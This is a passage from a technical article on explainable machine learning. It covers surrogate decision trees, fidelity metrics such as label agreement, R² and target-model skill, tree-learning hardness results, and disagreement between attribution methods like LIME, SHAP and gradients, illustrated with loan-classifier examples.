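A complete tree makes it easy to search for counterfactuals that meet conditions set by the user. Sokol and Flach looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict "golden retriever" while the ball stayed visible. They had to cover three patches, including the dog's face, which gave "golden retriever" a probability of 54%. They also found that the network could still predict "tennis ball" with the ball covered, if one more patch was covered too. Both results are exact, because the complete tree lists the network's outputs for all 256 versions of the photograph. They are also strange, and the tree can't show whether the network has learned something odd about dogs and tennis balls or just responds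 unpredictably to pictures with black patches.

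## How large must a faithful tree be, and can people still read it?

The loan tree has three leaves, while the complete tree for the dog photograph has 256, even though it covers only altered versions of that one picture. A tree's size depends largely on how well its tests fit the classifier's decision boundary. Most trees test one feature at a time, so each test is a vertical or horizontal line on a graph of income and savings. Apart from its rounded corner, the loan classifier's L-shaped boundary consists of two such lines, which makes it much easier to copy than a sloping boundary.

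### The staircase

Suppose another bank rescales income (x) and savings (y) to run from 0 to 1, and approves every applicant with x + y of at least 1. Its applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. A linear model with two equal weights reproduces this rule exactly.

A tree has to approximate the slope with steps. Cut the square into n vertical strips, each 1/n wide. In each strip, ask whether y is above the height at which the boundary crosses the middle of the strip. The tree then gives the wrong answer in two small triangles per strip, one on each side of the middle. The boundary drops by the same distance as it moves across, so each triangle is 1/(2n) wide and 1/(2n) high, with an area of 1/(8n²). Over all 2n triangles,

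error = 2n × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n)

A tree needs n = 25 strips to reach 99% fidelity. Each strip needs one leaf for approval and one for rejection, so the tree has 50 leaves. For 99.9% fidelity, it would need 500 leaves. A strip of width w adds w²/4 to the error, so the same number of strips with unequal widths would do worse. Widening some strips would add more error than narrowing the others would remove.

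Adding features makes the tree larger. If the bank adds a third feature z and requires x + y + z to be at least 1.5, the same construction uses square columns instead of strips and needs roughly a thousand leaves for 99% fidelity, while the linear model needs one more weight.

To look up one applicant, a reader follows a single path through the 50-leaf tree. If the questions about x are in a sensible order, no path has more than six questions. One path, for example, rejects applicants whose x is between 0.40 and 0.44 and whose y is below 0.58. That rule is fairly accurate for those applicants, but a reader would have to compare many such paths before noticing that the bank just adds x and y.

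A tree that can test weighted sums of the inputs, as soft decision trees do, copies this bank's rule with a single test, but such a test is harder to read than one that uses a single input.

### Turning a forest into one tree

Some classifiers, such as random forests, are ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to compile such an ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input.

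Every question in the ensemble has a cut-off. Together, the cut-offs divide the input space into small boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant within each box. The smallest tree for a region R then follows from the smallest trees for its parts:

leaves(R) = 1, if the ensemble gives the same class everywhere in R

leaves(R) = minimum over all cuts of [leaves(one side) + leaves(other side)], otherwise

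The program solves each region once and stores the answer, a technique called dynamic programming. Because it evaluates each question together with the questions that can follow it, it also handles the bank that approves applicants with a high income or high savings but not both. Greedy tree-growing has no basis for choosing a first question in that case, because neither question improves the tree on its own.

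The difficulty is the number of regions. Ten cut-offs on each of ten features produce 11¹⁰ boxes, or about 26 billion, and most regions combine several boxes. Vidal and Schiffer therefore use bounds to skip cuts that can't lead to a smaller tree. They found optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest, and describe these trees as typically simpler and more interpretable than the ensembles.

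Simpler than a forest can still mean very large. Take an ensemble of nine trees that each ask one yes/no question about a different feature and then vote, with the majority deciding. A single tree has to keep asking until one side has five votes. If approval still needs a votes and rejection b, the next answer reduces one of these numbers by 1, so

leaves(a, b) = leaves(a − 1, b) + leaves(a, b − 1)

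with a single leaf as soon as either number reaches zero. Starting from five and five, this gives 252 leaves. The order of the questions makes no difference, so no smaller tree exists. With 21 voters, the smallest tree has 705,432 leaves. A linear model needs only 21 equal weights, because counting votes is adding.

Finding the smallest faithful tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all ensembles. According to Vidal and Ferry, even deciding whether a given tree and a given ensemble always agree is NP-hard. This is easy for two trees, because a program can compare every pair of leaves that some input could reach together. But an ensemble of ten trees with eight leaves each has up to 8¹⁰ combinations of leaves, more than a billion. Requiring agreement only in a box around one case, or only in regions that contain data, can reduce the work.

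### Neural networks as trees

In many neural networks, the non-linear step between layers is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For all inputs that switch the same units on and off, the remaining calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the network behaves like a linear model.

This means a tree can reproduce the network exactly. It checks layer by layer whether the number entering each unit is positive, and each leaf contains the linear model for one combination of answers. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every ReLU network without loops, as Aytekin had observed in 2022. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure for building one from the weights of a network with a single output. The conversion in *Efficiently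 Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) is exact when the non-linear steps consist of straight pieces. It can also approximate curved steps with straight pieces, but this may require many more regions.

A tiny network shows what such a tree looks like. With income in tens of thousands and savings in thousands, as before, let

output = ReLU(income) − ReLU(income − savings − 1) − 3

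and let the bank approve when the output is at least 0. Income is never negative, so the first unit is always on or has an input of exactly zero, and the tree only has to ask about the second:

- income − savings above 1: the output is savings − 2, so approve if savings are at least 2
- income − savings at most 1: the output is income − 3, so approve if income is at least 3

This network approves exactly those applicants who earn at least 30,000 and have at least 2,000 in savings. The ordinary loan tree expresses that rule in two questions. The converted tree starts by comparing income in tens of thousands with savings in thousands, which means nothing to a lender. It does this because it copies the steps of the network's calculation, which can be much stranger than the rule they implement.

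For larger networks, size is the bigger problem. M units allow up to 2^M combinations of on and off, although no input produces some of them. A single layer of M units over d features can divide the input space into at most

C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, d)

regions, where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of M. With 100 units and 10 features, that is about 19 trillion. One path can contain 100 questions, each about a weighted sum of all ten features. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* acknowledges that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

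In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used the same fact in the opposite direction, designing a special type of network in which M neurons represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The branches and leaves share parameters, which makes the network much smaller than the tree would be if written out in full.

For a single case, converting the network to a tree gives more information than the gradient alone. The weights in the leaf are the gradient of the network's output, and the path to the leaf defines the exact region where that linear model holds. This answers the objection that a gradient applies only at a single point, but the region may still be tiny, and describing it can take an inequality for every unit in the network.

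### How hard is it to find a small tree?

Even if a classifier has a small faithful tree, a program still has to find it. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) studied this problem in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*. In their setting, some tree with s leaves matches the classifier f on every input. The program can query f on any input and draw random inputs from a distribution D. It must produce a tree with s leaves that agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs from D.

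They proved that, unless NP = RP, there is some fixed ε above zero for which no program can always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the number of features. If NP equalled RP, randomised programs could quickly solve many problems that most researchers believe are intractable. The result holds even if f is not a black box and the program gets full descriptions of D and f, with f written out as a tree.

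The proof uses networks of points joined by links. Each feature stands for a point, and f outputs 1 only if exactly two features are on and their points are linked. A good tree first tests the features for a vertex cover, which is a set of points that touches every link. If all of those features are off, the output must be 0. A smaller cover allows a smaller tree, so a program that found small trees would also find small covers, which is NP-hard. The full proof uses an enlarged version of f, in which the cover's size affects the tree's size more. Being able to query f doesn't make the problem easier, because anyone with the list of links can already work out f's outputs.

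*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the program may return a tree with C times as many leaves as the smallest one, for any constant C. However, the proof allows less error as C grows.

These theorems leave many questions open. The table shows what researchers know about programs that can make queries, where n is the number of yes/no features.

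| What the program must produce | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| Tree with s leaves, any distribution | Not possible in polynomial time unless NP = RP |
| Tree with at most C × s leaves, any distribution | Not possible in polynomial time unless NP = RP |
| Tree with up to n^(O(log s)) leaves, any distribution | Possible in time n^(O(log s)) |
| Tree, if all inputs are equally likely | Possible in almost polynomial time |
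| Certain formulas or polynomials instead of a tree | Possible in polynomial time |

The method in the third row dates from 1989, and nobody has found one that guarantees smaller trees in similar time. Koch and colleagues consider it reasonable to conjecture that the method is optimal, but no one has ruled out a fast program that always finds a tree with, for example, s² leaves.

The distribution matters because the proof concentrates D on a few difficult inputs. With 20 points there are at most 190 links but 1,048,576 inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a single-leaf tree that always predicts 0 is right more than 99.98% of the time. A bank's applicants aren't spread evenly across all combinations of features, nor are they chosen to be difficult, so the bank can't tell from the theorems whether its classifier will be a hard case.

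More recent work mostly refines these results. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a slower method for equally likely inputs that also tests whether the data satisfy that assumption well enough for its guarantee to hold. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that queries can speed up this kind of learning much less than one might hope. If the program has only random examples, as Tan and colleagues did when they tried to imitate COMPAS, even the last row of the table no longer applies. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time method can learn all functions with small trees from such examples, whatever form its output takes.

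People can solve many practical cases despite NP-hardness. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose optimisation software has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. Several studies they cite found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy ones. SPLIT, a recent hybrid, optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly and fills in the rest greedily. This is much faster than optimising the whole tree and nearly as good.

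Those programs learned from true labels. Vidal and Ferry suggested using a classifier's outputs instead but didn't test the idea. It seems worth trying, particularly where a greedy program misses a small tree. But the guarantee would cover only the sampled inputs, and no solver can find a 20-leaf tree with 99% fidelity for the sloping boundary if none exists.

### Conditions that a decision doesn't need

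A small, perfectly faithful tree can still give a poor reason. In the loan tree that starts with income, an applicant who earns 50,000 and has 500 in savings follows the path

income at least 30,000, savings below 2,000: reject

The condition on income is true of this applicant but irrelevant to the rejection, because the tree rejects everyone with savings below 2,000, whatever they earn. Income appears on the path only because the tree tests it first. If the bank copied the path into a letter, the applicant might wonder whether their income had counted against them.

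A set of conditions is a sufficient reason for a decision if every input that meets them gets that decision. It is minimal if dropping any condition would make it insufficient. Here, "savings below 2,000" is a minimal sufficient reason, and the full path is sufficient but not minimal.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined how common such redundant conditions are. They first proved that these conditions are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of m criteria. A tree has to test the criteria one at a time, so one path consists of m − 1 criteria that the applicant fails, followed by one that the applicant meets. Meeting that last criterion is enough for approval. Reordering the tests changes which criterion comes last, but some path always has m conditions where one would be enough.

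They then trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI (IAI) and the older Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). IAI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with a redundant condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of the input space on those paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Highest share of the input space for any dataset | 89% | 98% |

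The input-space figures cover every possible combination of feature values, including those that no real case has, so the share of actual people who would get a redundant reason could be higher or lower.

A path in a large tree can contain far more tests than are needed to explain its prediction. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, five or six features were enough to explain a path of length 40, although part of the reduction may be because the path tests some features more than once. Small trees also have redundant paths. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues took from textbooks and other publications had at least one. In published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. Making a tree as small as possible therefore doesn't ensure that its paths give concise reasons.

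Removing the redundancy is easy. A program takes each feature on a path in turn, ignores the conditions on it, and checks whether an input that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different decision. If one could, the program restores the conditions; otherwise, it drops them permanently. For the IAI trees, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, but any minimal one has no unnecessary conditions. Anyone who shows people paths from a tree should probably remove the redundant conditions first.

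A minimal reason can still leave out another important reason. An applicant who earns 20,000 and has 500 in savings reaches a "reject" leaf after one question, whether income is below 30,000. Low income is a minimal sufficient reason, but so is low savings, which the path doesn't mention. If this applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again with the same savings, the bank will still reject them.

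When a tree is a surrogate, sufficient conditions guarantee only the tree's decision, not the classifier's. For example, "income at least 30,000 and savings at least 2,000" guarantees approval by the loan tree, and neither condition is redundant. But the loan classifier gives an applicant with exactly those amounts a score of 0.25 and rejects the application.

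## How closely do the approximations match the classifier?

Errors like this one are rare for the loan tree, which matches the classifier's decision for about 99.4% of evenly spread applicants. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier rejects about 75.6% of these applicants, so a model that rejected everyone would match it that often.

The tree's errors also all go in the same direction. The classifier rejects everyone the tree rejects, and also rejects about 2.6% of the applicants the tree approves. This is the relevant error rate for an applicant who meets both of the tree's conditions, and it is four times the overall rate.

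### Label agreement, squared error and R-squared

Researchers also call the share of matching decisions label agreement. For scores, a common alternative to the average squared difference is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between g and f) / (variance of f)

R² is 1 for a surrogate that matches the classifier perfectly, 0 for one that gives everyone the classifier's average score, and negative for one that does worse than that.

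The table shows these measures for three surrogates for the loan classifier. The constant model gives every applicant the average score of 0.25 and therefore refuses them all. The linear model is a linear function of income and savings, fitted to minimize squared error. The tree gives each applicant the average score of the applicants in the same leaf.

| Surrogate | Label agreement | Average squared error | R² |
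|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75.6% | 0.138 | 0 |
| Linear model | 92.3% | 0.051 | 0.63 |
| Two-question tree | 99.4% | 0.013 | 0.90 |

All three measures rank the surrogates in the same order here, but they miss different things. Label agreement doesn't measure differences in the scores. The tree gives 0.86 to everyone it approves, while the classifier's scores for those applicants run from 0.25 to almost 1. Squared error barely increases when a surrogate outputs 0.49 and the classifier outputs 0.51, even though their decisions differ.

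R² depends on how much the classifier's scores vary. Among applicants who earn between 45,000 and 55,000 and have at least 3,500 in savings, every score is above 0.99. A surrogate that gives them all the average score is never off by more than 0.005, yet its R² is 0.

An approximation can also get a high R² entirely by separating broad groups. The tree's R² of 0.90 comes only from differences between leaves, because the tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a milder version of this when they used one language model as a stand-in for another. For one pair of models answering yes/no questions, the squared correlation between their scores was 0.66 across all questions, but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no.

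For models that predict amounts, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides the difference between each pair of predictions by the larger of the two. This makes errors comparable across scales, but it also makes tiny differences between small predictions count heavily. Predicting 0.002 instead of 0.001 counts as much as predicting 1 instead of 0.5.

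### The choice of test inputs

The loan tree's 99.4% agreement with the classifier applies only when applicants are evenly spread. Among those who earn between 30,000 and 35,000 and have between 2,000 and 2,500 in savings, the tree agrees only about 52% of the time. They make up about 1% of all applicants, so they barely affect the overall rate.

The problem is worse when nobody knows what the real inputs look like. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict which of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan would default. They then treated the clients' records as confidential, generated random inputs, and fitted a tree to the network's predictions for those inputs. The tree matched the network's predictions 82.7% of the time on the random inputs, but only 25.3% of the time on the real data.

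The tree first split on whether one past payment had exceeded 373,000. If it had, the tree predicted no default, whatever the client's payment history. This split divided the random inputs into two useful groups, but only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Nearly all the others fell into a single leaf, which predicted default. Someone without the real records would have seen only the 82.7% figure.

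Marton and colleagues avoid queries by training a second neural network, called an I-Net, to turn a network's parameters directly into a tree. The I-Net is trained on many artificial networks and needs no data from the network it explains. Across eight datasets, its trees had an average fidelity of 86.2% on real data, compared with 73.2% for trees built using the best method tested for generating random inputs.

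For the credit-card network, the I-Net's tree reached 75.8% fidelity, about the same as always answering "no default" would. The failed tree predicted default for almost everyone and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict default for about a quarter of clients.

Even with real test data, agreement can be high on average but poor on the cases that matter most. People often want an explanation because they suspect the classifier has made a mistake. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained small neural networks on four datasets and fitted trees to the networks' outputs, using a simple version of TREPAN that generated no new inputs. They measured label agreement separately on the test cases the networks got wrong.

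| Dataset | Agreement on all test cases | Agreement on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% |

There were only two classes, so the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a mistaken network. It correctly classified more than half of the cars that the network got wrong, which makes it a poor guide to why the network made those mistakes. But that figure is probably based on only 13 mistakes, and the drop for contraception was small.

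Lal and Mithal's own method works through the network neuron by neuron and produces a list of rules that always gives the same output as the network. The list for the income data has 12,802 rules.

Another way to stop easy cases from inflating the average is to leave them out. If the classifier makes the same decision for everyone near a case, even a constant surrogate matches it perfectly there. *EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) therefore counted only cases with a decision boundary nearby. On these cases, LIME's label agreement was 69% for a network that assessed the health of fetuses, 65% for one that predicted loan outcomes, and 28% for one that predicted reoffending. The networks chose between three, six and eight classes respectively, and a surrogate can be wrong in more ways when there are more classes. LIME's surrogates hardly changed between similar cases, so checking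 whether similar cases got similar explanations wouldn't have revealed how inaccurate the surrogates were.

### Target-model skill

Burger proposes reporting how much better a surrogate is than a simple reference model, as weather forecasters do when they compare a forecast with the average for the season. With D for the average squared difference from the classifier's scores and r for the reference model,

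target-model skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A target-model skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier. A skill of 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it is worse. If the reference is the classifier's average score on the test inputs, skill equals R².

The formula also works for decisions coded as 0 and 1. With "refuse everyone" as the reference, the loan tree's skill is about 0.97. With "no default" as the reference, the I-Net's tree for the credit-card data has a skill of only about 0.04. These scores show the difference between the two trees much more clearly than their agreement rates of 99.4% and 75.8%. Calculating skill also requires people to name a reference, and a weak one can make any surrogate look good.

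Burger justifies using squared differences with the Brier score, a common way to score forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If an event has probability f, forecasting g instead makes the expected score worse by exactly (g − f)². So if the classifier's probabilities were correct, the average squared difference would be how much relying on the surrogate instead worsens the expected score.

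Burger tested whether a surrogate can match a classifier well on average across a neighbourhood but still make errors near the case being explained. He trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 locations where its probability was almost exactly 0.5. He drew 3,000 random points around each location and fitted a logistic surrogate, which has a straight decision boundary. He then scored the surrogate on 4,500 new points.

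| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Average squared error | Target-model skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were least accurate near the cases they were meant to explain. At the cases themselves, they were off by 0.19 on average. The overall score did not reflect this because few of the random points fell close to those cases. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its decisions made almost no difference.

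This test was deliberately hard, since every case lay on a curved boundary and the neighbourhoods were wide. But a small change could reverse the decision for people near the boundary, so a local explanation should be accurate there. Burger recommends choosing test inputs to suit the purpose and reporting the error at the case, near it and across the neighbourhood.

In his experiments on census records, LIME's linear surrogate also produced impossible scores. For real people similar to the person being explained, 18% of its scores were below 0 or above 1, compared with under 4% when he fitted the surrogate to real records.

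### Linear models, trees and neural trees inside LIME

If a surrogate fits badly because it is too simple, a more flexible one should help. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tests this by comparing three kinds of surrogate inside LIME. The new kind starts as an ordinary decision tree. Its questions are then made gradual, as in a soft decision tree, and gradient descent adjusts them to match the target model more closely.

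The model being approximated was a neural network with four hidden layers, trained separately on each of eight datasets. Five tasks involved classification, and the three marked with an asterisk involved predicting a number. The table gives the average R² on the altered copies that LIME generates around each case.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
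| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California house prices* | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes progression* | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices* | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree did best on seven datasets but was clearly worse than the linear model on the Ames house prices. The ordinary tree was also worse than the linear model on two of the datasets, possibly because the network's predictions there were close to a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps.

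How a method draws its samples also affects how closely it matches the classifier. GLIME, which keeps LIME's linear model but samples differently, scored higher than the neural tree on the Ames data (0.91) and the breast cancer data (0.83).

The researchers also added hidden layers to the target network one at a time. They report that the linear model's fidelity fell fastest, often to below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers. The ordinary tree did slightly better at first, but its fidelity levelled off or declined after two or three layers. The neural tree's fidelity stayed high throughout.

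I treat this trend with some caution. The paper describes the experiment as covering five datasets but plots eight. In the main comparison, the network had four hidden layers and the linear model never scored below 0.24. A deeper network doesn't necessarily learn a more complicated function. All the R² values come from generated copies, so they don't measure how well the surrogates match the network on real cases.

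The extra fidelity has drawbacks. When the researchers refitted the neural tree on fresh random copies, its feature weights varied more than the linear model's, especially for the digits. On a scale where 1 means the weights always point in the same direction, the linear model scored 0.98 and the neural tree 0.82. Gradual questions are also harder to follow than yes/no questions, and the researchers didn't test whether people could understand them.

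### Matching outputs for different reasons

Suppose again that a classifier uses only savings, and that the applicants with savings are exactly those who own a home. A surrogate that uses only home ownership would then match the classifier on every applicant, even though the classifier doesn't use home ownership. An applicant who believed this explanation might spend all their savings on a home, and the classifier would then reject them.

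*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is how well the surrogate's outputs agree with the target model's, from internal fidelity, which is whether the surrogate reaches its outputs the same way the target model does. The home-ownership surrogate has perfect external fidelity on the bank's records but no internal fidelity.

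A common way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the features by their importance to each model and compare the rankings. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two alternatives. One is to count how many of the most important features the two models share, and the other is to compare the models' counterfactuals.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models' answers to 3,270 yes/no questions about short texts. They also removed one sentence at a time and compared how much each model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences supported it. But the gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions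 that both models got right. The study used full language models as approximations of each other, rather than simple surrogates.

Comparing feature importance can expose the home-ownership surrogate if the method varies savings and home ownership separately. But so can label agreement if the test includes people with a home and no savings. Many importance scores, including Shapley values, depend only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same output for every input get identical scores, even if they work differently inside. For example, the small ReLU network that compares income with savings makes the same decisions as the two-question loan tree, so no test based on those decisions can distinguish them.

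Bonasera and Carrizosa compare the structure of rules extracted from a random forest with that of the forest's trees. They count how many trees share at least one complete path with the rules, and how many share at least one condition. The second criterion is easy to meet, because a single shared condition such as "income at least 30,000" is enough, even if the rest of the tree is different.

### Matching the model but not the data

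A surrogate can also match a model closely but miss what makes the model good at its task. Eshbaugh studied this in *Faithful to What?* (2025) for regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. His linearity score is the R² between a network's predictions and those of the linear model that best fits them.

As a check, he trained a network on noisy data from the curve y = x · sin(x). The network fitted the curve almost perfectly, and its linearity score was about zero, as it should be for a curve that no straight line fits well.

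He then trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so a linear surrogate reproduced its predictions well. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

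The network predicted insurance costs better than an ordinary linear model, and the surrogate, which was fitted to the network's predictions, did worse than both. The surrogate's last place is unsurprising, because the ordinary linear model was fitted to the actual costs. But the result also shows that a surrogate can capture 92% of the variation in a network's predictions and still miss the part that makes the network more accurate than a linear model. Someone who wanted to know what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the data.

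A high fidelity score shows that a surrogate closely matches the network, but it doesn't show whether the network can be trusted. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% by income. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity, was about 0.65 both for those districts and for the richest 10%, which the network had never seen. In the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the richest districts, the network's error rose to 0.93 and the surrogate's only to 0.84, so the surrogate became more accurate than the network, although its fidelity barely changed.

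## Do different approximations of the same classifier agree?

Applicant B earns 30,000, has 4,000 in savings and narrowly misses the loan. The classifier's gradient at B is about 1,500 times as large for income as for savings. But if we switch features off by setting income to 10,000 and savings to zero, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The bank could therefore correctly apply a standard method and tell B either that only income matters or that income and savings matter equally, depending on the method it chose.

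The gradient measures how a slightly higher income would change B's score, while the Shapley values divide up the difference between B's score and that of someone with little income and no savings. An applicant who sees only a list of weights can't tell which of these it shows.

### One procedure with different settings

Han and colleagues attribute such conflicts to different settings of a single procedure. All eight methods they analyse fit a linear surrogate near a case, but they differ in the inputs on which the surrogate has to match the classifier, and in whether it has to match the classifier's scores or its slopes (the gradient).

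| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The case plus random noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The case plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant without on/off features) | The case plus normally distributed noise | Scores |
| Gradient × input | The case multiplied by a factor very close to 1 | Slopes |
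| Integrated gradients | The case multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | The case with random features off, weighted towards few | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | The case with random features off, under Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | The case with one feature off at a time | Drop in score |

For SmoothGrad, the derivation is short. A linear surrogate has the same slopes w everywhere, so matching slopes means choosing w to minimise

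average of |∇f(x + ε) − w|²

over the noise ε. The value with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values is their mean, so w is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. For integrated gradients, the noise is a factor that shrinks all the features together towards zero. By the chain rule, each slope with respect to that factor includes the feature's own value, and the best w is the average gradient times the feature values. That is the integrated-gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

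This extra multiplication can change the ranking of the features even when the classifier is linear. For example, if a bank's score is 0.10 × income + 0.12 × savings, and applicant A has an income of 5 and savings of 4, the gradient is 0.10 for income and 0.12 for savings, which ranks savings first. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP with a baseline of zero give 0.50 for income and 0.48 for savings, so they rank income first. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in tens of thousands instead of thousands, the gradient for savings would be ten times as large, but the other methods would still give savings 0.48.

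Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the classifier's own weights when the classifier is linear. For numerical features, this rule favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. For binary features, such as the presence of a word, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. The rule makes sense for predicting the effect of a change, but it is less convincing as a general test of quality, because anyone who knows A's income can divide 0.50 by 5 to recover the weight.

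Whether a surrogate has to match scores or slopes can matter surprisingly little. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same weights on average if they use the same noise. C-LIME leaves out LIME's bins, its distance weights and its limit on the number of features. Both methods converge to

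φᵢ = cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is the case plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a regression line. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a theorem which shows that a function's average slope over a normally distributed cloud of points equals the slope of the regression line through that cloud.

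C-LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it shares SmoothGrad's problem with saturation. In tests on data about Polish companies and online shoppers, about 100 noisy copies were enough for C-LIME and SmoothGrad to agree closely, far fewer than the theory required.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem concerns surrogates that have to match the classifier on different inputs. To prove it, they take any fitted surrogate and find the input, however far away, where its error is largest. They then define a neighbourhood along the line from the case being explained to that input. The surrogate's worst error in this neighbourhood is at least as large as the best possible surrogate's worst error over the whole input space. The theorem doesn't rule out a surrogate that works well in several modestly sized neighbourhoods, because the neighbourhood where it does badly may have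 to extend far from the case.

The same choice of how to change the features also affects tests meant to determine which method is best. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy, altered the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the on/off methods and integrated gradients did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

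### How often explanations conflict in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Nearly all said that the sizes of the weights weren't comparable between methods. They cared about whether the top features were the same, in the same order and with the same signs. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-one of the 25 had run into disagreements, but the sample was far from random, since the researchers recruited through the explainability groups of three companies.

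From these answers, Krishna and colleagues built six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position. If one method's top three features are income, savings and age, and another's are savings, income and debt, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Two more measures also require the signs to match. The last two compare how the explanations order a set of features the user chooses.

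They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used enough samples for the weights to settle, so random variation was not the main cause of the conflicts.

For a neural network on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs conflicted with each other. Han and colleagues' analysis predicts this division. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

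Feature agreement looked better, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. The measure therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on a classifier of news articles. For the news classifier, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 positions. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both switched patches on and off, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

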